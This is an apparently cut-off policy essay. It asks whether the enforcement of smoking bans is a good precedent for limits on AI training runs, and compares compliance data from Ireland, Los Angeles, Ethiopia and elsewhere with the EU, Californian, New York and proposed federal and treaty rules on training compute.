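# Smoking Bans as a Precedent for Enforcing Limits on AI Training Runs

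## What smoke-free laws and training-run limits require

A smoke-free law forbids smoking in enclosed workplaces or public places, such as offices, restaurants and bars. Legislatures passed the first near-total versions in the 1990s and 2000s. In several countries, more than nine in ten of the premises that inspectors visited were complying, although many people had predicted that nobody would be able to enforce the laws, least of all in pubs. The authorities achieved this with few inspectors and modest fines.

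Training-run limits are a newer idea. They would cap, license, pause or forbid the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models above a set size. Advocates fear that larger and more capable models will bring dangers ranging from cyberattacks to the loss of human control. Critics commonly reply that no government could enforce such a limit, and people once said roughly the same about banning smoking in bars. Smoke-free laws therefore look like a precedent, but how good a precedent depends on what each kind of rule requires and whom it binds. Smoke-free laws bind many smokers, employers and publicans, while a training-run limit would bind a few rich companies that can move or hide their work.

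### Smoke-free laws

Smoke-free laws forbid smoking only in the places they cover, so a smoker who takes a cigarette out to the pavement is usually obeying the law. California's workplace law applies to "enclosed" places of employment, so a restaurant may still let customers smoke on the patio, according to the California Air Resources Board's *California Tobacco Laws that Reduce ETS Exposure* (ETS is environmental tobacco smoke, the smoke that bystanders breathe). The law exempts most private homes and has no force in casinos on tribal land, although many of those casinos have voluntarily gone smoke-free.

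Liability usually falls on both the smoker and whoever runs the premises. California's labour code forbids anyone to smoke in an enclosed workplace and forbids employers to knowingly permit it. An employer who puts up signs and asks a smoking customer to stop has complied, and does not have to throw the customer out. In Ireland the occupier or manager commits an offence alongside the smoker, but has a defence if they made all reasonable efforts to prevent the smoking.

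Governments mostly assigned smoking inspections to officials who already had other reasons to visit the premises. California left inspection to local agencies such as health departments. Ireland gave much of the work to environmental health officers, who were already checking restaurant kitchens.

The main dates are these:

- **1995.** California becomes the first US state to ban smoking in nearly every workplace, restaurants included.
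- **1998.** The California ban reaches bars, taverns and gaming clubs, which the legislature had given extra time.
- **2003.** New York City's ban, bars included, takes effect in March, and a statewide law follows in July.
- **29 March 2004.** Ireland becomes the first country to ban smoking in enclosed workplaces nationwide, pubs included.
- **2005.** The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, enters into force. Article 8 obliges member states to protect people from tobacco smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places.

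Under Article 8, each state writes its own law and enforces it with its own officials, without an international inspectorate. In 2007 the treaty's members adopted guidelines that recommend making the owner or manager responsible for compliance and concentrating enforcement on businesses.

### Training runs, compute and chips

A current AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets them. Software passes text or other data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times, often over weeks or months. Developers first pre-train the model on a huge, general body of data, then adapt it to particular uses in post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

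Compute is the processing power that all this consumes. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens in the training data)

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or a fragment of one), and its developer pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A training threshold is an amount of FLOP written into a rule that applies only to training runs above it.

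FLOP count the total operations in a training run, not how fast the chips perform them. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip often used as a yardstick, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision common in AI work. One chip is far too slow for a large run, so developers link thousands of them by fast network connections into a cluster that works on one model. A data centre is the building that houses such clusters, with the power supply and cooling they need. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half its top speed would reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

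### Reporting duties, licences, caps and pauses

Rules on AI training take several forms that are easy to confuse. A reporting duty allows a developer to train a model of any size if it gives certain information to an authority or the public. A licensing requirement makes training unlawful until an authority approves it. A cap forbids any training run above a given size, regardless of who the developer is or how careful its plans are. A pause forbids an activity until a set date or until a condition is met, such as the opening of a regulator.

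A smoke-free law sets a cap of zero on smoking in the places it covers. It requires no reports and, exemptions aside, provides for no permits. An equivalent AI law would have to ban some training runs outright, and none of the European, Californian or New York statutes on advanced AI does so.

The EU AI Act comes nearest to close supervision, though developers need no permission to start training. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce its risks. According to the Commission, its power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. Officials can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, according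 to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, uses a threshold ten times higher. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts such a run. Most of the duties, however, fall only on "large" frontier developers, which Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* identifies as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, these companies must publish transparency reports and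 a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state's Office of Emergency Services must set up a channel for reports of serious incidents.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the thinking behind SB 53. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies some power to check. The purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. That is a sensible aim for a first law, but SB 53 sets no limit on how large a model a company may train.

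New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office inside the state's financial regulator will write the detailed rules (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The original version covered models that had both used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

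### Bills that would go further

Several bills in the US Congress would do more than require reports, but none has passed. Those introduced in the present Congress will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027 and would have to be reintroduced.

The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban and a pause. The ban covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The pause covers "advanced AI development" and would last until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI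 Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the bill as a permit system after that point. Developers would have to give the agency complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure. The head of the agency would decide what counts as "advanced", using a threshold that could change with the technology. Penalties would include long prison terms.

The draft Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is milder as written but could lead to a cap. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, one of them a Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a fuller discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the discussion draft would let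 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to set and respect limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Compute is the most obvious input to limit, so the clause could produce a limit in FLOP, but only if CAISI chose to write one.

Hashim and colleagues call this the first bill to tackle the pace of development directly, which seems inconsistent with the Sanders and Casar announcement unless a pause does not count as doing so. They also point out the draft's main weakness, which is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

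According to the same article, two rival bills would not restrict training itself. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Under either bill, a company could in principle finish a training run of any size before the government had to make a decision.

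California may act on AI training before Congress does. In December 2026, state lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The moratorium would pause a kind of research, regardless of the size of the training run.

### The MIRI treaty proposal

The most explicit proposal for limiting training runs is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would combine a cap on training runs with a licensing requirement.

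Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Any further training of a model that predates the treaty would be capped at 10^23 FLOP, so developers could not escape the limit by building on an older model. A developer would need permission for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Before the run, the developer's government would have to report the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP to a central technical body. Inspectors from the United States and inspectors from China, both present at the facility, would then each have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques from an approved list. Anyone could train below 10^22 FLOP without permission. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

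An earlier draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allowed a run in the middle band to go ahead if the authority had not answered within 30 days, unless the authority gave notice that it needed longer. Under the later text, a lack of response counts as a refusal.

The treaty would also regulate hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and register the location, type and number of their chips. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

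The largest cluster that can legally go unregistered, sixteen H100s, performs about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at top speed. At that rate, it would need the following times to reach the thresholds in the various rules. Real clusters run well below top speed and would take longer.

| Total FLOP | Rule that uses the figure | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft: approval required above this | about 1 week |
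| 10^23 | MIRI draft: cap on further training of older models | about 10 weeks |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft: cap on all training runs | about 2 years |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | about 20 years |
| 10^26 | SB 53 and RAISE Act: covered models | about 200 years |

The cap is strict by current standards. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much compute as it allows, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. They describe their numbers as best guesses and accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. They also want to restrict some research into AI methods, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. Smoke-free laws never needed such a provision, because cigarettes were not being redesigned to produce the same smoke from less tobacco.

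### The argument from precedent

Campaigners already compare AI with tobacco. Andrea Miotti, who founded the nonprofit ControlAI and wants a global ban on superintelligence, draws comparisons with tobacco regulation in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*. Tobacco regulation in general is a broad subject, however. It includes taxes, advertising bans and health warnings, most of which have little bearing on whether a government can enforce a prohibition. An argument from smoke-free laws in particular would be narrower, and would run like this:

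1. Where smoke-free laws took effect, compliance was high.
2. Enforcement was light: inspectors were few and fines modest.
3. Light enforcement was enough because violations were visible, someone on site could stop them, and cheating paid little.
4. Training-run limits have these features, or lawmakers can give them these features.
5. Training-run limits can therefore achieve high compliance with light enforcement.

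The first two premises are documented, though the figures vary with who counted, where, and how soon after the law began. The third is a causal claim and much harder to establish. Where compliance was high, violations were visible, a responsible person was on site, and people gained little from cheating. But there had also been long public campaigns about the harm of second-hand smoke, and smokers could easily step outside. If the campaigns and the easy alternative were the main reasons people complied, a training-run limit could have every feature in the third premise and still fail.

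Most of the difficulty is in the fourth premise's phrase "or lawmakers can give them". A passer-by can smell cigarette smoke but cannot tell a training run from any other work inside a data centre. If a developer rents its chips, the company that owns them might be able to stop a forbidden run, much as a publican can stop a smoker, but a developer that owns its data centres has no outside owner to stop it. The gain from an illegal run could also be enormous. The argument therefore depends on lawmakers designing a system with chip registers, duties on suppliers and inspectors who have access to data centres.

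Each feature that lawmakers have to build makes enforcement heavier, which is in tension with the conclusion. The MIRI draft would require inspectors from two governments to be in the building before a medium-sized run could begin. Such a system might well work, but Ireland's experience with smoke-free pubs is weak evidence that it would.

The conclusion may also fall short of what advocates want. A city where nine bars in ten comply with a smoking ban has much cleaner air than before. But Scher and colleagues hold that nobody anywhere can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, and a limit meant to prevent that could fail even if nine developers in ten complied.

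## Compliance rates: how they were measured and where they fell short

Officials and researchers did not all measure the same thing when they calculated compliance rates for smoke-free laws. *Compliance with smoke-free legislation in public places* (Chowdhury, Sunna et al., 2023) examined 635 indoor places in the Bangladeshi city of Sylhet. It found nobody smoking in 88% of them, but rated only 11% as in good compliance with the law.

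A compliance rate is the share of inspected or sampled premises that were obeying the law. It depends on which premises the inspectors chose, whether anyone was expecting them, what time they arrived and what they counted as a violation.

### Choosing the premises, the hour and the test

Inspectors tend to go where they expect violations, so their records may understate overall compliance. Researchers who want an average rate choose premises at random. The mix of premises also affects the rate. People rarely smoke in offices and shops once a law forbids it, so a sample with many offices and few bars will produce a high rate.

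Advance warning can hide violations because smokers can put out their cigarettes before an inspection. The Sylhet team arrived unannounced but asked the person in charge for consent before looking round. They found butts or ash in 36% of indoor places but saw someone smoking in only 12%. Some of the butts were no doubt old, but some smokers may have had time to stub out. *Compliance with smoke-free laws in hospitality venues in Ethiopia* (Deressa, Hirpa and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using observers who posed as customers.

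Measured compliance can also depend on the time of day. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2002), in *Compliance with the California Smokefree-Bars Law*, observed 35 bars in Long Beach, California, at six points between autumn 1998 and spring 2001. Compliance was worse in the early evening than in the daytime on every measure. They reported that smoking in stand-alone bars fell at first, then began to rise after autumn 1999. Part of that rise may come from the change of hours, because they visited only in the daytime until spring 2000, when they added evening visits.

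The measured compliance rate also depends on the test used. The most direct test is whether anyone is smoking, but a cigarette lasts only a few minutes, so a short visit can easily miss it. Ashtrays and butts stay around longer, though a butt may be from the night before. A no-smoking sign is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether people smoke there.

Researchers also use instruments. Portable monitors can count the fine particles that burning tobacco gives off, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across (PM2.5), but kitchens and traffic produce them too. Saliva tests can detect cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. Cotinine is a much better sign of tobacco than PM2.5, but the person tested may have breathed the smoke at home.

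### Ireland's first year

The Office of Tobacco Control's *Smoke-Free Workplace Legislation Implementation* (2005) covers the period from 29 March 2004, when the Irish ban began, to the end of March 2005. Environmental health officers carried out 42,706 inspections. Premises passed if nobody was smoking and there was no evidence that anyone had been. The pass rate was 94% overall but 89% for licensed premises (essentially pubs and bars).

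Licensed premises passed 14,759 of 16,509 checks, which leaves 1,750 failures. They accounted for 39% of all inspections but 72% of the 2,424 failures across all types of premises. A check on licensed premises was about four times as likely to end in failure as a check anywhere else.

The Irish Times' *Inspectors find 95% compliant with smoking ban* gives the corresponding results from a later annual report, which appear in the last column here:

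| Type of premises | Inspections, first year | Failures, first year | Failure rate, first year | Failure rate, later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed premises | 16,509 | 1,750 | 10.6% | 14% |
| Hotels | 1,725 | 112 | 6.5% | 5% |
| Restaurants | 7,615 | 179 | 2.4% | 2% |
| Other | 16,857 | 383 | 2.3% | 2% |
| All | 42,706 | 2,424 | 5.7% | 5% |

The overall compliance rate rose from 94% to 95% even though the failure rate in pubs rose from 11% to 14%. This happened because pubs fell from 39% of inspections in the first year to about a quarter in the later one. With the first year's mix of premises, the later overall rate would have been about 93%.

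Compliance in Irish pubs may have been falling, but inspectors were also getting better at finding violations. The Office passed complaints to the enforcement agencies, which prioritized them. In its Western area, where the compliance rate was only 89% across all types of premises, officers had moved quickly from routine visits to targeting premises they suspected of breaking the ban.

The nine-month figures fit this explanation, though they do not prove it. The Office of Tobacco Control's *Smoke-Free Workplaces in Ireland* (2005) puts compliance in licensed premises at 90% up to the end of 2004. The full-year figure was 89%, so the rate in the first three months of 2005 must have been roughly 85%.

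The types of premises that failed the smoking test most often did best on signs, so judging compliance by signs alone would have made pubs look more compliant than restaurants. In the first year, 92% of licensed premises had the required no-smoking signs, compared with 85% of restaurants and 81% of "other" premises.

Compliance also fell short outside pubs. In a separate programme for offices, factories and similar workplaces, the Health and Safety Authority carried out 7,480 inspections in 2004 and recorded 92% compliance. The lowest rate was 89%, in transport, storage and communications.

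The public's impressions were more favourable than the inspectors' records. In surveys for the Office of Tobacco Control, 98% of people who had been to a pub in the previous fortnight said the atmosphere was not smoky, compared with 46% before the law. This is consistent with the inspection results, because a customer in the main bar would hardly notice somebody smoking in a back room, and a busy pub that obeys the law contributes many more survey answers than a quiet one where the regulars smoke.

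### Official rates in England, Scotland and Italy

British officials reported even higher rates, partly because they set an easier test. *Smokefree England at 18*, a review by Judge commissioned by the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health, gives a rate of 98% for the first nine months of the English ban. Between July and November 2007, authorities inspected 355,159 premises and passed 348,503 of them, according to The Caterer's *English public continues to back smoking ban*.

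English premises passed inspection unless there was evidence that the management knowingly permitted smoking. If an inspector found a customer smoking in the toilets without the landlord's knowledge, the pub could still pass. In Ireland the same pub would have failed. The English failure rate of 1.9% and the Irish rate of 5.7% are therefore not comparable.

Scotland's test was similar to England's. Officers there judge whether managers have taken all reasonable precautions to deter smoking, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Legislation by Country/Jurisdiction*. Three months into the Scottish ban, 99.4% of the premises that councils had inspected were complying, the NZ Herald reported.

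*Impact of Scotland's smoke-free public spaces legislation 20 years on* (Riches, Buckton and Reid, 2026) describes a study in which researchers interviewed the owners, staff and customers of eight Scottish bars. All eight imposed the new rules, but compliance varied during the first year. Most breaches were unintentional and ended quickly, while deliberate ones usually happened at the edges of the premises. Riches and colleagues also note that violations were more common in rural and disadvantaged areas. A bar with occasional violations could have passed a council inspection without hiding anything.

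Some governments count penalties, which measure how often authorities act on violations. In England, authorities inspected more than 600,000 premises in the ban's first two years and took action on fewer than 4,000 occasions, according to the Local Government Association's *A breath of fresh air*. That rate of less than 1% is well below the failure rate in the first months, so most failures evidently led to no formal action.

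Italy's figures have the same limitation. Between January and March 2005, a special corps of carabinieri made 5,597 inspections and issued 272 fines, 183 to owners and 89 to smokers, according to Bridge, in *Inside Track*. That is 4.9 fines per hundred inspections, but one incident can produce two fines and a warning produces none, so this rate doesn't show how often people broke the ban. The Local later reported that 2% to 3% of about 36,000 Italian inspections a year led to fines. It contrasted Italy with Germany, where researchers had found "massive violations" and some venues were using exemptions to let people smoke.

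### Measuring the air

Air measurements do not depend on an inspector's leniency. Patient Care Online's *Smoking Ban Clears the Air in Irish Pubs* describes a study of 42 Dublin pubs by Luke Clancy, of the Research Institute for a Tobacco Free Society, and colleagues. The researchers monitored each pub for at least three hours before the ban and returned a year later in the same month, on the same weekday and at the same time of day. PM2.5 had fallen by 83.6%. Benzene, a carcinogen in tobacco smoke, had fallen by 80.2% in the 26 pubs where they measured it. They saw nobody smoking in the pubs after the ban.

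That last result is hard to reconcile with the official failure rate of 11%. If each pub visit had an 11% chance of finding a violation, the chance of finding none in 42 visits would be below 1%. Perhaps Dublin's pubs complied more than pubs nationally, or perhaps inspectors had lowered the official compliance rate by choosing suspect premises. Either way, the ordinary Dublin pub probably complied better than the national figure for pubs implies.

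British researchers recorded falls of about the same size. Riches and colleagues cite an 86% drop in PM2.5 across 41 Scottish pubs two months after the ban. Judge cites a study of English bars in which tobacco smoke exposure, also measured by PM2.5, was 93% lower after two months and 84% lower after a year. Occasional smoking in a pub corridor would barely affect these averages, so the air can be much cleaner even though some violations continue.

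The Dublin study is strong evidence because Clancy's team went back to the same pubs. A single reading is much harder to interpret. *Second-Hand Tobacco Smoke Exposure* (Hirpa, Mdege and colleagues, 2024) reports air measurements from 144 hotels, restaurants, bars and similar venues in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. Pollution exceeded a World Health Organization standard in almost 64% of the venues. It also did so in 69% of the restaurants, although the observers saw nobody smoking in any restaurant. Cooking fires and traffic probably explain much of this. Venues with smokers had a higher median reading than venues without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

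Particle counts are still informative when the change is large enough. *Exposure to secondhand smoke in hospitality settings in Ghana* (Singh, Okello and colleagues, 2020) reports a median PM2.5 level of 14.6 micrograms per cubic metre in 152 venues in 2019. Earlier researchers had found medians of 553 in 2007, before Ghana's law, and 439 in 2015. Separate surveys are weaker evidence than return visits to the same premises, but particles from kitchens are unlikely to account for a thirtyfold fall since 2015.

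Cotinine tests measure how much smoke people have breathed, wherever they breathed it. In Scotland, the share of non-smokers with no detectable exposure rose from 12.5% in 1998 to 81.6% in 2016, as Riches and colleagues report. Progress has since slowed, and in 2024 almost a quarter of non-smoking adults still had measurable cotinine, according to the University of Stirling's *Second-hand smoke exposure down 96% since Scotland's smoking ban, study shows*. Much of that smoke may come from private homes, where the law does not apply, so the figure does not measure how often people violate the ban.

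### Random samples in Los Angeles County

The best evidence of how often people smoked in an ordinary bar comes from Los Angeles County. *Long term compliance with California's Smoke-Free Workplace Law among bars and restaurants* (Weber, Bagwell and colleagues, 2003) reports on a survey that began in 1998, the year the ban took effect in bars. Each year, the researchers drew a random sample from the county's roughly 9,000 bars and restaurants licensed to serve alcohol.

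Every summer until 2002, about 130 health inspectors working in pairs visited the sampled premises on a single weekend, between 6 and 10 in the evening. They came unannounced and had a legal right to enter every part of the building. From 2000, trainers told them to look round as soon as they walked in, before anyone could put out their cigarettes. An establishment failed the main test only if the inspectors saw a customer smoking indoors. They noted smells and cigarette butts but did not count them as violations.

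In 1998, 92.2% of bar-restaurants passed this test, and by 2002 the figure was 98.5%. The rate for stand-alone bars, which serve little or no food, was 45.7% in 1998. It rose to 55.9% in 1999 and 67.0% in 2000, barely changed in 2001, and reached 75.8% in 2002. So people were smoking in more than half of these bars six months after the law began to apply to them, and in about a quarter four years later. San Francisco's 2002 rates were similar, at 80.0% for stand-alone bars and 98.2% for bar-restaurants.

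The improvement in compliance looks real. Telling inspectors to look round at once should have helped them catch more smokers and lowered the measured rate, but the rate kept rising. The share of stand-alone bars with ashtrays also fell, from 63.6% to 30.5%.

About 18% of the establishments were stand-alone bars, which makes it possible to work out a rate for the whole county in 2002:

0.18 × 75.8% + 0.82 × 98.5% ≈ 94%

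In a county with 94% compliance, the same as Ireland's headline figure, customers were smoking in one in four stand-alone bars, and those bars accounted for more than three-quarters of all violations.

The Los Angeles data also show that complaints can be a misleading measure of compliance. The county received 880 smoking complaints in 1998 and 111 in 2002, a fall of 87%, while the share of stand-alone bars with customers smoking fell by only a little over half, from 54% to 24%. Some people had presumably given up complaining or stopped going to bars where others smoked. Ireland's Office of Tobacco Control saw complaints fall from 677 in the first month or so to between about 100 and 210 a month afterwards, and took the decline as a sign of high compliance. The inspection results supported that conclusion, but the decline in complaints would not have been enough evidence by itself.

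### Ethiopia, Turkey and Ghana

In other countries, even the overall compliance rate was poor. Ethiopia passed a strict law in 2019 that allows no indoor smoking rooms. In December 2022, Deressa and colleagues sent observers to 1,370 hotels, restaurants, bars and nightclubs in ten cities, between 5 pm and midnight. They sat down, sometimes ordered food or drink, asked to buy cigarettes, and stayed for about half an hour. They saw people smoking indoors in 32.2% of the venues. The figure was about two-thirds for bars and nightclubs but less than a fifth for cafés with restaurants.

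A 2021 study reported smoking in only 7% of Ethiopian bars, restaurants and cafés. Deressa and colleagues suggest that the earlier team visited at different times, included a different mix of venues, and worked in regions where fewer people smoke. Their own estimate is probably too high for the country as a whole, since they picked cities with high smoking rates and the districts in those cities with the most venues. The true national figure may well lie between the two estimates.

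Compliance varied widely across the ten cities, although the same national law applied in all of them. Observers saw smoking in 7% of venues in Jigjiga and 70% in Semera-Logia. Yet Semera-Logia had the highest share of venues with no-smoking signs (67%) and Jigjiga the lowest (8%), so an inspector who checked only for signs would have ranked the worst city first. Signs may still help, because smoking was about a quarter less common in venues that had them, after the researchers adjusted for city, type of venue and other factors.

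Compliance in Turkey varied widely by type of venue. Navas-Acien, Çarkoğlu and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with smoke-free legislation within public buildings*, sent observers to 884 public places in 12 cities, including schools, hospitals, shopping malls, restaurants and bars. They saw smoking indoors in 16.4% of them. They saw it in only 7% of restaurants, but in 80% of bars and nightclubs (63 of 79), more than three years after the law began to apply there.

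In Ghana, Singh and colleagues saw nobody smoking in 98 of 101 hotels and 8 of 22 bars and pubs. Ghana's partial ban permits smoking in designated areas, though few of the venues had one.

### Composite scores

Some researchers combine several tests into one score, and the result can look far worse than a simple count of smokers. In Sylhet, Chowdhury and colleagues averaged seven indicators:

- nobody smoking: 87.9%
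- no smoking area where the law forbids one: 99.6%
- no butts or ash: 64.3%
- no ashtrays, matches or lighters: 88.3%
- a no-smoking sign on display: 22.2%
- signs at the entrance and in other prominent places: 5.4%
- a sign that meets the legal specification: 1.4%

The average of the seven indicators is 52.7%, which the researchers report as overall compliance. Three of the seven are about signs, and counting signs only once, using the 22.2% figure, would raise the average to 72%. The score therefore depends partly on how the researchers divided up the law, as well as on what people in Sylhet were doing.

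Ghana's average score of 63.1% is flawed because venues could lose marks for being stricter than the law requires. One of the six indicators is the presence of a designated smoking area, which only 6.6% of venues had. Ghanaian law allows such areas, but a venue that bans smoking altogether has no use for one. Without this indicator the average would be 74%. Singh and colleagues also report that only one venue, a hotel in Kumasi, met every indicator, but a venue could do so only by having a smoking area.

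Counting only venues that meet every requirement also produces low compliance rates in Ethiopia. Deressa and colleagues classed 12.8% of indoor venues as fully adherent, meaning they met all eight of the law's supporting requirements, such as having signs and selling no tobacco. They assessed separately whether anyone was smoking indoors, and 67.8% of venues passed. In Addis Ababa, Hirpa and colleagues found that 23.6% of venues met every indicator and that people were smoking cigarettes in 29.2%.

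A sensible proxy for compliance, such as the presence of ashtrays, can work in one country and fail in another. In Turkey, observers saw ashtrays in 63 of the 79 bars and nightclubs, and people were smoking in the same number. Navas-Acien and colleagues also cite a study of 75 hospitality venues in five Greek cities that found a strong association between ashtrays and PM2.5 levels. In Ethiopia, however, 95% of venues had no ashtray on view although people were smoking in almost a third of them, so an ashtray count would have made compliance look about as high as in Ireland.

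Composite scores are still useful to a health ministry that wants to know which parts of its law people are ignoring, including the rules on signs and ashtrays. But the number of people doing a forbidden activity matters most for judging whether a government can stop it. By that measure, Sylhet and Ghana look considerably better than their composite scores suggest, though their bars and busiest public places look considerably worse than the overall averages.

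### The bars behind the averages

The same pattern appears in rich and poor countries, under strict and lenient tests, and whether the overall rate is good or bad:

| Place | Violations, all premises | Violations, bars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, first year | 6% | 11% | Office of Tobacco Control |
| Ireland, later year | 5% | 14% | The Irish Times |
| Los Angeles County, 2002 | 6% | 24% | Weber and colleagues |
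| Turkey, 2012–13 | 16% | 80% | Navas-Acien and colleagues |
| Ghana, 2019 | 18% | 64% | Singh and colleagues |
| Ethiopia, 2022 | 32% | 66% | Deressa and colleagues |

The rows are not comparable with one another, because the mix of premises and the tests differ. Within each row, however, bars did worse than the average, usually by a wide margin. (The Irish figures are for licensed premises, and the Turkish ones include nightclubs.)

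The obvious explanation is that people who drink in bars often want to smoke while they do it, and an owner who stops them risks losing their business. Weber and colleagues found that compliance differed by type of licence even among stand-alone bars in Los Angeles. In 2002, 90% of those licensed to serve only beer had no customers smoking, compared with 72% of those that also served wine and spirits.

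The manager's attitude seems to matter too. About half the managers and staff whom inspectors interviewed in stand-alone bars wanted the law repealed. Of the bars where the interviewee wanted repeal, 57% were free of smoking, compared with 89% of the bars where the interviewee did not. Riches and colleagues likewise report that differences between Scottish bars were often due to the competence and attitudes of the management.

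The manager's opinion may not have caused the violations, since a landlord whose regulars all smoke has good reason to dislike the law. Among bar-restaurants, 96% of those whose staff favoured repeal were free of smoking, compared with 99% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Opposition to the law apparently had little effect where few customers were pressing to smoke. This suggests, but does not prove, that customer demand mattered more than the manager's opinion.

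High averages therefore came partly from premises such as restaurants and shops, few of which had much reason to defy the law once it was in force. Compliance was harder to achieve in pubs and nightclubs, where it ranged from 89% in Ireland to 20% in Turkey. Ireland and Los Angeles show that governments can get most bars to comply, but in Los Angeles this took years, and some bars were still not complying when the survey ended.

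### A percentage of a handful of developers

Inspectors in Ireland made more than 42,000 checks, so a few hundred more or fewer failures would scarcely have changed the national compliance rate. If a training-run limit applied in practice to ten frontier developers, a violation by one of them would lower the rate from 100% to 90%, which is still slightly higher than the rate in Irish pubs.

The regulator could also make the compliance rate look better by counting more developers. Thousands of companies and universities train AI models, and nearly all of them stay far below any threshold under discussion. Including them would push compliance above 99%, much as shops and offices raised the Irish average, but the rule would not affect them. The limit is meant to restrain the few developers with the money, chips and commercial reasons to train something bigger, and these are the ones who resemble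 the bars.

The regulator also couldn't infer much about future compliance from a good record. Suppose each of ten developers had a one-in-ten chance of breaking the limit in a given year, independently of the others. All ten would still comply in about 35% of years, since 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35. A first year with 100% compliance would therefore be weak evidence that the limit was working. Los Angeles could learn a great deal from a random sample because it had thousands of bars, but a regulator with ten developers would have to examine every one repeatedly.

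Paperwork would be the easiest part of compliance to measure. An official can confirm from a desk that a developer has published the framework that SB 53 requires. Under a training-run limit, a regulator could likewise count registrations and signed declarations and report perfect compliance without inspecting a data centre. But the paperwork could be in order while developers broke the limit. Semera-Logia had the most no-smoking signs of the ten Ethiopian cities, yet people were smoking in 70% of its venues.

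## Why smoke-free laws needed little policing, and who could report a training run

Smoke-free laws are a standard example of a self-enforcing law, one that people obey mainly because of social pressure and changed norms, with little official action. Most people would keep obeying such a law without officials to enforce it, because somebody nearby would object if they didn't, or because they would be embarrassed. By contrast, many motorists feed parking meters because they fear the penalty, and would stop if the wardens disappeared.

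A law can be self-enforcing even when it is unpopular with the people it restrains. Thomson and Wilson (2006), in *One year of smokefree bars and restaurants in New Zealand*, report that only 42% of smokers supported the country's ban on smoking in bars in April 2005, four months after it began. Yet a survey of 193 bars that month found people smoking in five, down from 183 the previous July. The share of customers who were smoking had fallen from 24% to 0.23%.

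### Three tobacco laws compared

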